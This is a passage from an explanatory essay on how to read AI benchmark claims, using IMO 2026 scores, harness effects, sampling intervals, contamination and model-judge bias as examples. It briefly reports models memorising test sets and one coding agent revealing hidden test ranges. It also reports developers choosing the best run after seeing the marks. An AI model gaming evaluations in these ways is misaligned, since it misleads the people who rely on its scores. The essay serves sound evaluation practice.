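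- Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, used versions of the problems that the startup Axiom Math had translated into Lean. A solution earned full credit if Lean accepted the proof and nothing otherwise. Their harness solved all six problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and again with Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
- *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that writes ordinary proofs and checks them in Lean. Its developers had the 2026 solutions marked twice, by OpenAI's Codex with reference solutions to hand and by a former IMO medallist.
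- Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems and announced on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42, as InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) reports.

People could call any of these results an "IMO score", along with those of the two earlier years.

| Year | System | Result | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two mathematicians, for Google DeepMind |
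| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | Official IMO graders |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to RedNote |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Unconfirmed |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | Cline's blind markers |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 42 | An AI auditor, with three past medallists reviewing |
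| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Zhang and colleagues' harness | 6 of 6 | Lean |
| 2026 | Das's four systems | 42 each | Das's own test |

Nemotron and DeepSeek V4 Flash both scored 30 points, but the scores are not directly comparable, because different people marked them and the systems ran in different harnesses with very different amounts of computing power. Cline can claim that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 on the 2026 problems under Cline's marking, and it can rank its eight models against one another because the same people marked them all. But the title of its article overstates the result. DeepSeek V4 Flash did not win IMO gold for 12 cents, because official graders never marked its proofs. The evidence shows only that it would have cleared the gold cutoff by Cline's marking.

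Hasan and colleagues are in a similar position. They can compare their five models with one another, which nobody can do from NVIDIA's single official result, but they do not know how the IMO's coordinators would have marked the proofs.

Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence than anyone else in the table that their proofs are correct, because Lean checks every step. This supports the claim that they proved all six problems in Lean. But calling the result "the perfect score on IMO" hides a difference in the task, since contestants do not receive a formal version of the problem. All-or-nothing marking can also change who appears to win gold. Nemotron would lose its two single points and finish on 28, one below the cutoff of 29. That cutoff comes from contestants who received partial credit, so evaluators shouldn't compare an all-or-nothing total with it unless the system solved everything.

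NVIDIA is entitled to claim 30 points at IMO 2026 under official marking. RedNote can make the same kind of claim about its 42 points, but anyone repeating it should attribute it to the company. Das can report his results, but they are of little use to a reader who doesn't know how he marked the proofs.

### Five claims from the Nemotron result

The comparison also shows how far a claim goes beyond the measurement. These five claims all start from Nemotron's 30 points, and each goes further than the one above it.

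| Claim | What differs from the measurement | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. NVIDIA's system scored 30 points at IMO 2026 under official marking | Nothing (identity case) | None, if the marks are right |
| 2. The same system would reach gold at another IMO | Tasks, comparison group, date | Repeated runs on other papers that it has not trained on |
| 3. Nemotron 3 Ultra solves olympiad problems at gold level in ordinary use | Also the system and the conditions | Tests of the ordinary model, with the time and computing power that users have |
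| 4. Nemotron 3 Ultra can do research mathematics | Also the kind of task and the marking | Results on research problems, judged by specialists or checked in Lean |
| 5. Nemotron 3 Ultra has expert mathematical reasoning | The object of the claim is now a construct | A definition, several different measures that agree, comparison with experts, and tests of rival explanations |

Only the first claim is identical to the measurement. A writer can safely add that the system "reached the gold-medal threshold", since this just compares two published numbers, the score of 30 and the threshold of 29.

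Nemotron's result gives little support for predicting gold at another IMO. The system solved four problems completely, but in 2025 four complete solutions earned 28 points, seven short of gold. The mix of problems matters too. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems AI systems solved that year were no harder than ones they could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything any system had solved. If the organisers had picked one more very hard problem, the same systems might have scored 28. NVIDIA has released 200 new olympiad problems, which other groups could use to test how consistent Nemotron's performance is. Results on these would be better evidence than another single IMO paper, although they would not show where the next gold cutoff will fall.

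The claim about ordinary use needs external validity because ordinary users run a different system from the one tested. Even if the full system won gold every year, a teacher would not know what to expect from one answer by the ordinary model. Evidence about single answers is also the easiest of the missing evidence to collect, since producing one answer takes far less computation than 384 attempts and several rounds of revision.

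Research mathematics is a different task. Kevin Buzzard, now a professor at Imperial College London, recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Riehl quotes him to warn against reading too much into AI's results. Buzzard did become a research mathematician, so his medal may have been a good predictor of what he could do ten years later. But people learn a great deal between school and a professorship, whereas a released model doesn't change unless somebody trains it further. Even a strong link between medals and later careers among humans would therefore not justify the claim about Nemotron.

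Direct evidence of research ability is better than an IMO score. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (June 2026) reports on First Proof, a set of ten problems designed to test how useful AI is for research. The best model got six or seven right. AI systems have since done much more, and Zhang and colleagues mention a resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof in Lean. One can argue from that proof, without an IMO score, that the system behind it can do research mathematics. But the proof is evidence only about that system, so NVIDIA would have to show that Nemotron can do similar work.

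"Expert mathematical reasoning" adds a construct and a new comparison group, since IMO contestants are school students. Success in research would help with the comparison, because experts do research. It would not show whether the system reasons well in general or only on particular kinds of problem. An evaluator could test this by changing familiar problems in ways that would not trouble an expert. The claim about research could also be true while the prediction of gold is false, since a system might produce excellent research over several weeks but do badly in a four-and-a-half-hour exam.

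## What to check when the claim and the measurement are the same

In "NVIDIA's system scored 30 points at IMO 2026", the claim and the measurement are the same, but "NVIDIA's system scores 30 points at the IMO" is also a prediction about later IMO exams. Headlines are usually in the present tense, so readers can easily miss the change.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to the paper, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. In that case, there is good evidence that one model did better on the test's questions, but not that it is better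 at similar questions in general.

### Sampling error on six problems

A present-tense claim that a system "scores" some percentage has to allow for luck in which problems were on the test. If the system solved a share p of n problems, the usual standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. For a system that solved 680 of 1,000 problems, the interval is 68% plus or minus about 3 points.

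With only six problems, the usual formula for a confidence interval fails. Nemotron solved four of the six completely, so the formula gives a 95% interval from 29% to 104%. For a system that solves all six, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the system is certain to solve every future problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results for which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They advise against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

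One of the methods they recommend is the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends for right-or-wrong scores. Its limits are:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives the range of true success rates that would make the observed result unsurprising. For four of six, p is 0.667 and n is 6, so the numerator is 0.987 ± 0.495 and the denominator is 1.640. Dividing gives an interval from 0.30 to 0.90.

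| Result | Share correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 67% | 30% to 90% |
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 44% to 97% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 61% to 100% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 680 of 1,000 | 68% | 65% to 71% |

A system could get a perfect score on an IMO paper and still fail more than a third of similar problems. Nemotron's interval should be calculated from its solved problems rather than its marks. Entering its 30 marks out of 42 gives a narrower interval, 56% to 83%, but the formula then wrongly treats the seven marks for one proof as seven separate questions.

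The formula also assumes that the problems are random, independent draws from a larger population. The IMO's Jury instead chooses six problems that make a suitable paper together, normally with the easiest at the start of each day and the hardest at the end. If every paper has a similar mix of difficulty, results should vary less from year to year than the formula implies. A system with a 95% chance of solving each of the four easier problems and a 10% chance of solving each of the two hardest would solve four on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 problems. A system with a two-thirds chance on every problem would also average four, but with a standard deviation of about 1.2.

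Nemotron failed only on Problems 3 and 6, which fits the first of these systems. But one exam paper cannot establish those chances, and a selected paper can also mislead in ways that no interval covers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Exam writers pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger ones. The Wilson interval for an IMO result is therefore only a rough guide to how little six problems can show. More exam papers would narrow the interval slowly. A system that solved 40 of the 60 problems on ten fresh papers would still have an interval from 54% to 77%.

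### Running the same test again

Language models usually give different answers when asked the same question again, so a score can also change when the problems stay the same. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that a system called Ultra-CC scored 535.4 points in a single live run at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO. That was 37.1 points more than the best human contestant. When its developers later ran their standard method on the same problems several times, the scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8.

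The best human scored 498.3 points, and the lowest of these runs scored below that. Every run scored above the gold cutoff of about 361. "Ultra-CC outscored every human contestant" is true of the live run, and "the method reaches gold on this paper" is well supported. "It outscores every human on this paper" is true on average but not every time. The live system also had some adaptations for the competition, so the later runs are a slightly imperfect guide to it.

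Repeating runs is easier than writing new problems, but it mainly reduces uncertainty about accuracy on the questions already in the benchmark. NIST separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. In its data, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at each question, but their accuracy varied more between questions. An evaluator would therefore learn less from asking the same table questions again than from asking new ones.

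Leaderboards often show a single ranking and leave out both kinds of variation. *MathArena* instead publishes a margin for each score and a range of ranks the model could plausibly hold. In one of its 2025 tables, OpenAI's o3 had 95.8% and a rank between 1 and 10, while GPT-5 had 91.7% and a rank between 1 and 17. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that GPT-5 was worse at these problems, which the evidence does not establish.

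### The score belongs to the model and its harness

A claim can also be wrong because it names only the model and not the harness. The clearest IMO evidence comes from Hasan and colleagues, most of whom work at SignalPilot Labs, the company behind the AutoFyn harness. They gave the 2026 problems to five models, running each one both in its provider's coding agent and in AutoFyn. In each AutoFyn round, agents propose and review competing proofs and search for counterexamples. The next round starts with only a written record of the previous round's findings.

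They marked both sets of proofs by the same all-or-nothing standard, with AI audits that past medallists reviewed.

| Model | Provider's harness | AutoFyn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | +2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | +6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | +6.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | +11.3 |

The figures for the last three models are averages of three runs. GLM 5.2 gained 11.3 points without any change to the model. It also overtook Claude Sonnet 5, which had beaten it when each ran in its provider's harness. Whether Sonnet 5 is better than GLM 5.2 at IMO problems therefore depends on the harness. But the harness did not make up for everything the models lacked, as none of the last three solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs.

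There are two reasons for caution about the size of these gains. Hasan and colleagues had an interest in AutoFyn doing well, so an independent group should repeat the comparison. They also acknowledge that the harnesses differed in running time, tools, access to outside information and the number of agents, and that they did not isolate the cause. The gains might come from AutoFyn's design, or mostly from giving the models more time.

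Zhang and colleagues, who also tested a harness they had built themselves, found a similar pattern. In OpenAI's Codex, open models did worse than GPT-5.6 in most of the four olympiads they tried. In the new harness, Kimi K3 got full marks in three of the olympiads and came close to GPT-5.6 in the fourth.

The effect appears in coding tests as well as olympiads. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Some differences come only from how well a harness is connected to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

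Researchers disagree about how much harnesses matter compared with models. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding study in which the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model, which moved them by 29.4. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed results across many benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

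Part of the explanation may be that the Harbor analysis assigns each harness a single effect across all models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* finds that a harness can help one model and hurt another. If so, gains and losses partly cancel in the average, although each may be large for a particular pair of model and harness. The average can still help someone decide in general whether to spend money on a better model or a better harness. Anyone reporting a score, however, needs to know about the specific pair that produced it, and should name both the model and the harness.

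### Contamination and fresh problems

The claim that a model scored 96% on a benchmark is true even if the model had memorised the answers. But the score would then be a poor prediction of how the model does on questions it has not seen. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually test for this contamination by writing new problems of the same kind and checking whether the score falls.

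A model's score can fall on a new test for more than one reason. In 2019 Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder, rather than because the models had adapted to the old test.

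GSM1k (2024) tested models on new problems matched in style and difficulty to those in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% for some families of models and hardly at all for others. Harder problems probably don't explain this, because they should have lowered accuracy for most of the models. Opoku and Banahene split the gap between old and new questions into the advantage from previous exposure and the difference the model would have shown anyway. An evaluator observes only the total, so to estimate the second part they wrote private questions that no model could have seen, reworded those as well, and measured the gap between the two versions.

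Rewording the old problems is easier than writing new ones, but it misses most of the effect of contamination. When Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on test questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. An evaluator who compared the two would find a gap of only 6 points and might conclude that the model was nearly uncontaminated.

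By late 2026 at least one model had memorised almost an entire test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined four base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, although none of them was in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in the original, and 35% of GPQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA.

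Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if each model had got every reproduced question wrong. Over 20 benchmarks, the ERNIE model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The new averages may be too low, since a model might have solved some of the reproduced questions without having memorised them. However, a model that reproduces no questions may still have trained on the test.

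The researchers also reran two coding agents on altered versions of 89 familiar tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell by 13.3 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 15.8. The ImageNet case raises the question of whether the altered tasks were simply harder. Another coding test provides more specific evidence about Kimi. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and hidden tests checked that each voice stayed within a certain range. The instructions didn't mention any ranges, but when the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges.

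The IMO guards against memorisation better than most tests, because the organisers keep the problems secret until the exam. Hasan and colleagues say the 2026 problems came out after all five of their models had finished training. This rules out memorising the problems in training, though a system with internet access could still look up solutions once people had posted them.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a subtler kind of contamination, in which the test problems are new but models have trained on so many problems with the same pattern that they can bypass the intended reasoning. This would weaken a claim about mathematical reasoning much more than the claim that a system solves IMO problems, since future IMO exams will probably contain familiar patterns too.

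New benchmark problems become contaminated over time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called a test the company had published in 2024 "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later reported that the best models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Coding models improved quickly in that time, but nobody can tell from those two scores how much of the rise was due to that improvement.

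### Wrong answer keys and the best of many runs

An answer key can contain errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions. A system that answers every question correctly will score 95%. If another system scores 98%, it must have matched at least 30 of the wrong answers, so it probably makes the same mistakes as the test-makers or had access to the key.

Coding benchmarks usually grade programs with a set of automatic checks, and weak checks let wrong programs pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method of adding stricter checks to SWE-bench Verified. The stricter checks rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 solutions that had passed the original ones, or about one in five. The five leading agents lost 14.6 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. A claim about the original score is still accurate if it means only that the solutions passed the original checks, but most readers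 would take "solved 80% of the problems" to mean that the programs worked.

An average score does not reveal which questions are faulty. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should publish every question, response and mark. Others could then look for suspicious patterns, such as strong models failing a question more often than weak ones. NVIDIA's published proofs serve a similar purpose.

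Reporting only the best of many runs can make a mediocre system look excellent. Take a system with a two-thirds chance of solving each of six problems. Its chance of a perfect score is (2/3)⁶, or about 8.8%. If its developer runs it ten times, the chance that at least one run is perfect is 1 − (1 − 0.088)¹⁰, or about 60%. The developer could then truthfully announce a perfect score for a system that solves four problems on average.

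A developer who picks the best run after seeing the official marks does something that a user with a new problem cannot repeat. Nemotron's harness also selected one proof from hundreds of attempts, but it did so without access to the marks, so anyone who runs the same system gets the same selection. Picking the best of ten harnesses or ten sets of instructions after seeing the marks has the same problem. A live competition is a good safeguard because entrants must submit before the marking starts.

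### How often benchmark papers make these checks

Few benchmark papers report even the statistical checks. Bean and colleagues, whose review also supplied the earlier figure on contested definitions, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Random sampling, which the formulas for sampling error assume, was also rare. 17.1% of the papers used it for at least some of their questions and 7.0% for all of them, while 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data. A further 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources, which makes contamination more likely.

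The papers came from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so practice may have improved since then. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. The experts had to use judgement, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Still, the share of papers using statistics would have to be several times higher than 16% before a reader could expect an interval beside a score.

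Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers report uncertainty for all main scores, test for contamination and keep some questions private for later use. A writer who only wants to repeat a score needs a shorter list:

1. Put the claim in the past tense, or give the number of problems and an interval and say how someone chose the problems.
2. Name the harness as well as the model, and say who ran the test.
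3. Find out how many runs there were, and whether anyone picked the reported one after seeing the marks.
4. Check whether the problems came out after the model's training ended and whether the system could look up answers. For an older test, look for results on fresh problems.
5. Look for known errors in the answer key or the automatic checks.
6. See whether the individual answers and marks are public, so that someone else can check them.

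## Checking whether the questions, marks and training share a source with the result

A score can pass all six of those checks and still be too high if the result and the standard used to judge it share a source, meaning a model, dataset or person that shaped both. Suppose a system writes 100 proofs, of which 70 are sound and 30 have a gap. A marker who misses one gap in ten will pass 73 of them. A marker trained on the same material as the system may find the same bad arguments convincing, miss half the gaps and pass 85. The overlap between system and marker would then add 12 passes without any improvement in the proofs.

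Vogel's driver could check the gauge only against its own readings. In AI evaluation, the check usually overlaps only partly with the result being checked, so evaluators have to ask how much of the score the overlap could explain. They can look for this overlap first in the questions, then in the marking, and then in the system's training.

### Who wrote the questions and reference answers

Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem openly in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, which describes 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote both the questions and the answers, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, rated a random tenth of them for quality. The researchers then gave more than 5,000 of the questions to seven models. Three model judges, one of them OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, compared each response with the reference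 answer and scored it from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with an average of 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 4.30.

OpenAI models wrote and checked the test and helped to mark it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest of the seven models. GPT-5 may well have been the best, and Naser and colleagues offer four arguments for trusting the result despite this overlap.

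They argue first that the benchmark only compares models with one another, and that mistakes in the reference answers "affect all models equally" and so cannot distort the ranking. This is true only if every model is equally likely to repeat the mistakes. Let *w* be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer, *a* a model's accuracy on the other questions, and *s* the chance that it gives the same wrong answer as the reference. On a test with right-or-wrong marking, its expected score is (1 − *w*)*a* + *ws*. Here is an invented case in which 5% of the reference answers are wrong:

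| | Model A, related to the model that wrote the answers | Model B, unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the reference is right (*a*) | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of repeating a wrong reference (*s*) | 60% | 10% |
| Expected score | 86.6% | 86.0% |

Model B is better at engineering, yet Model A ranks first.

Wrong reference answers probably don't explain all of GPT-5's lead on ERI. If repeating a mistake raised its score on a question by two points, about one reference answer in twelve would have to contain such a mistake to produce the lead of 0.17. The effect of similar style is harder to rule out. The judges saw GPT-5 Mini's answer to every question and gave their top score to answers that were both accurate and well explained. If GPT-5 explains things much as GPT-5 Mini does, a slight preference for the familiar style could add 0.17 points even if the references contained no mistakes.

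The second argument is that the models that wrote, answered and marked the questions "share no training pipeline". This is hard to accept when GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 Mini all come from OpenAI. The other two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3, each also marked a model from their own company. The paper has better evidence that the judges didn't favour particular models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest and Mistral Small 3 the most lenient, and these differences were consistent across all seven models. If GPT-4.1 Mini had favoured GPT-5, its marks for that one model should have been unusually generous. But this comparison cannot detect an advantage that comes from the reference answers, since all three judges used the same ones.

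The remaining two arguments rely on agreement between strong models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions, and Naser and colleagues infer that the reference answers to those questions are sound, because otherwise at least one model would have answered differently. These models scored 3 or lower on only 1.7% of the questions, which Naser and colleagues treat as an upper limit on the share of invented reference answers. It cannot be an upper limit, because it leaves out every mistake that the models share with the reference. Such mistakes are quite possible in engineering. Naser and colleagues acknowledge that some answers may cite superseded standards, and three models trained on the same old documents could all give the same outdated answer.

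The planned expert check of a sample of the answers would be much stronger evidence. The sample need not be large. If engineers checked 300 randomly chosen reference answers and found no mistakes, the true error rate would very likely be below 1%.

A benchmark can also use models to write its questions and answers but take the content of the answers from another source. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its questions about research papers on exchanges between the papers' reviewers and authors. GPT-4o split each exchange into separate points, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the points as questions and answers, and GLM-4-Plus discarded the poor ones. The researchers later tested newer models from the same three families, but the content of each answer came from the paper's authors, and human annotators checked the whole test set.

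A common source could still affect the wording of the questions and which ones were kept, but any such effect was too small to put GLM-4.7 first. It came last among the six general language models that read the papers as text, with 53.0% on a combined measure of correctness and completeness, while GPT-5 came first with 68.2%. The low rank doesn't prove that GLM-4.7 had no advantage, because its score on questions from another source is unknown.

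### Selecting and testing with the same data

Even if people write every question, the questions can share a source with the result when models' answers determine which ones are kept. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, for this. They say its organisers chose five models and kept only questions that all five had failed. This puts those five models at a disadvantage and makes any new model look better by comparison.

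Neuroscientists call this kind of error double dipping, a term Kriegeskorte and colleagues popularized in 2009. Brain scans cover thousands of locations, and a researcher might pick the ones that responded most strongly to a stimulus, then use the same scans to test whether those locations respond to it. The test will nearly always succeed, because the researcher has already excluded the locations where it would have failed. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the error more generally as using the same data to define what to test and then to test it.

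A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose models A and B each solve half of a big pool of problems, and that solving a problem has nothing to do with whether the other model solves it. On 100 problems, we would expect this:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 25 | 25 |
| A fails | 25 | 25 |

Models A and B are equally good, each solving 50 problems. If an evaluator keeps only the 50 problems that A failed and scores the same answers, A gets 0% and B gets 50%. If the evaluator instead keeps only the problems that A solved and B failed, as Wohnig and colleagues imagine, A gets 100% and B gets 0%.

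A second run would correct this only if A failed through bad luck. In that case, A will solve about half of the 50 problems next time, and the difference will disappear. If A is weak at geometry and most of the 50 are geometry problems, it will fail them again, and the evaluator will need fresh problems from the original pool. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, mentions an equivalent remedy, which is to select brain regions with an independent dataset. The study analysed the whole brain instead, so it had no selection to correct for.

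Luck clearly played a part in one result from NVIDIA's work on Nemotron. Moshkov and colleagues tried out designs for the system on 30 development problems, which they chose based on the ordinary model's results in a preliminary run. That run had produced no accepted proof for ten of them. In a later run, the same model reached an accepted proof on 23 of the 30, so it must have succeeded on at least three of those ten. The two runs may have had different settings, but someone who compared only these two results could easily have reported an improvement in a model that had not changed.

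Selection can also make a test look more valid than it is. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes questions about data such as heart traces and share prices. The system works from templates, each of which can generate many questions, and tests them on weaker and stronger models. It discards any template on which the weaker models do better.

Discarding templates on which weaker models beat stronger ones is a sensible way to remove broken questions, since a question that only weak models get right often has a wrong answer in its key. But stronger models' higher scores on the remaining questions can't then be used as evidence that the exam measures ability. Suppose two models are equally good at this kind of question, and by luck each beats the other by 10 points on half of the templates. If the system discards the half on which the supposedly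 weaker model won, the other model will lead by 10 points on all the rest. The filter would also remove a template on which a generally weak model really was better at reading heart traces, a result that could be useful to a hospital.

### Who marked Nemotron's proofs

The 2026 IMO is an unusually clear test of model judges, because official human markers graded the same proofs. During the exam, Nemotron's harness estimated its own score. The two specialised versions of the model each judged every proof eight times, and the harness accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. After the exam, Moshkov and colleagues had a separate jury of models from three other companies mark the best proofs from 0 to 7: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

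The two estimates rose together throughout the run, which on its own would be a good reason to trust both. At the deadline, both estimates of the total were roughly 32 points, while the official markers gave 30.

All of the difference came from Problems 3 and 6, the two that the system had not solved. The model judges must have given these a total of about four points, compared with two from the official markers. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot" in marking by models. The two-point error is small, but it would have made a system with an official score of 28 appear to win gold.

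Some of the error may have arisen because neither set of model judges had the IMO's marking scheme. A human marker without it might also give two points where the official markers give one. The harness never fully accepted either proof, so its judges detected that something was wrong and misjudged only how much the partial work was worth. Whatever the cause, both sets of judges made the same error on the same two problems, so it is difficult to call the jury an independent check on the harness.

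This also matters for the paper's estimate of how reliable the harness's verifier was. The researchers compared the verifier's verdicts with the jury's on 300 proofs of their development problems, counting a proof as correct if the jury gave it 7. The verifier accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs (its false-accept rate) and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones (its false-reject rate). Together with the number of proofs it accepted, these rates imply the following counts.

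| | Jury gave 7 | Jury gave less than 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted | 23 | 2 |
| Verifier rejected | 100 | 175 |

The verifier rejects four out of five correct proofs, and the researchers wanted it that strict. Accepting a bad proof ends the search for a better one, while rejecting a good proof only causes delay, because the proof stays in the pool and the harness can still submit it.

Both rates depend on the jury being right. If the verifier and the jury both miss a gap, the proof is counted among the 23 correct acceptances. If human experts found serious gaps in five of those 23 proofs, the verifier would have accepted seven bad proofs out of 182, a false-accept rate of 3.8%. The jury may also have wrongly passed some of the 100 proofs that the verifier rejected, in which case the true false-reject rate is lower than 81.3%. Moshkov and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0% to 2.7%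 for the false-accept rate, which allows for chance in which problems they used but not for mistakes by the jury.

More precisely, then, the verifier accepted 1.1% of the proofs *that the jury considered incorrect*. The researchers also filled the set with difficult proofs that had scored well, so the rates are better for comparing verifiers than for predicting how often a verifier will be wrong in normal use.

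### How well models mark olympiad proofs

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026) tested 20 models as markers against human experts. Most of the researchers work at Huawei, one of the companies that announced a perfect score at the 2026 IMO. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lose a certain number of marks under the marking scheme, such as using a lemma without justifying it. Two experts then marked each of the 48 flawed solutions from 0 to 7.

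They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The formula is

κ = 1 − Σ*wO* / Σ*wE*

where the sums run over every possible pair of marks, *O* is how often the pair occurred, *E* is how often it would occur by chance, and *w* is proportional to the square of the difference between the two marks. A disagreement of four marks therefore counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

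| Markers compared | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| One human expert with another | 0.76 |
| Models with experts, given a correct solution and the marking scheme | Below 0.70 |
| Models with experts, given neither | 0.53 at most |

Human experts disagreed too. They gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and came within one mark of each other 85% of the time. The models' errors were often in one direction. In a closer comparison of four models, three gave between 1.4 and 2.2 marks too many on average, even when given the marking scheme. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too strict by about 0.6 marks.

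Nemotron's jury worked without a correct solution or a marking scheme, the condition in which the models did worst. Its members were not the models in that closer comparison, and a panel may do better than a single marker, so we can't assume the 0.53 holds for the jury. People planted the errors in these 48 solutions, and errors an AI system makes itself may be easier or harder to find. But the result is a good reason to ask for human marks before relying on a small difference between two systems.

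Asking the same model to mark again doesn't help much. Taking the most common of 16 marks from one model raised agreement with the experts by only about 5% over a single mark. Voting can correct random errors but not a mistake the model makes every time, and the researchers had set the models to give fairly consistent answers, which left few random errors to correct.

Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 write a larger set of flawed proofs, and they left that model out of the tests because models tend to favour their own work. This was sensible, but another of their results suggests it may not be enough. The tested models' agreement with the correct marks was 0.07 lower on the solutions with human-made errors than on a matching set by Claude. If the researchers had used only Claude's proofs, they would have overestimated how well the models mark proofs.

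### What a different model family fixes

Developers often defend a model judge by pointing out that it comes from a different company than the system it marks. The Nemotron results include a proof whose score depended on this. The proof relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample refutes its answer. Three versions of Nemotron judged it eight times each and gave it full marks all 24 times, but the jury gave it 0.

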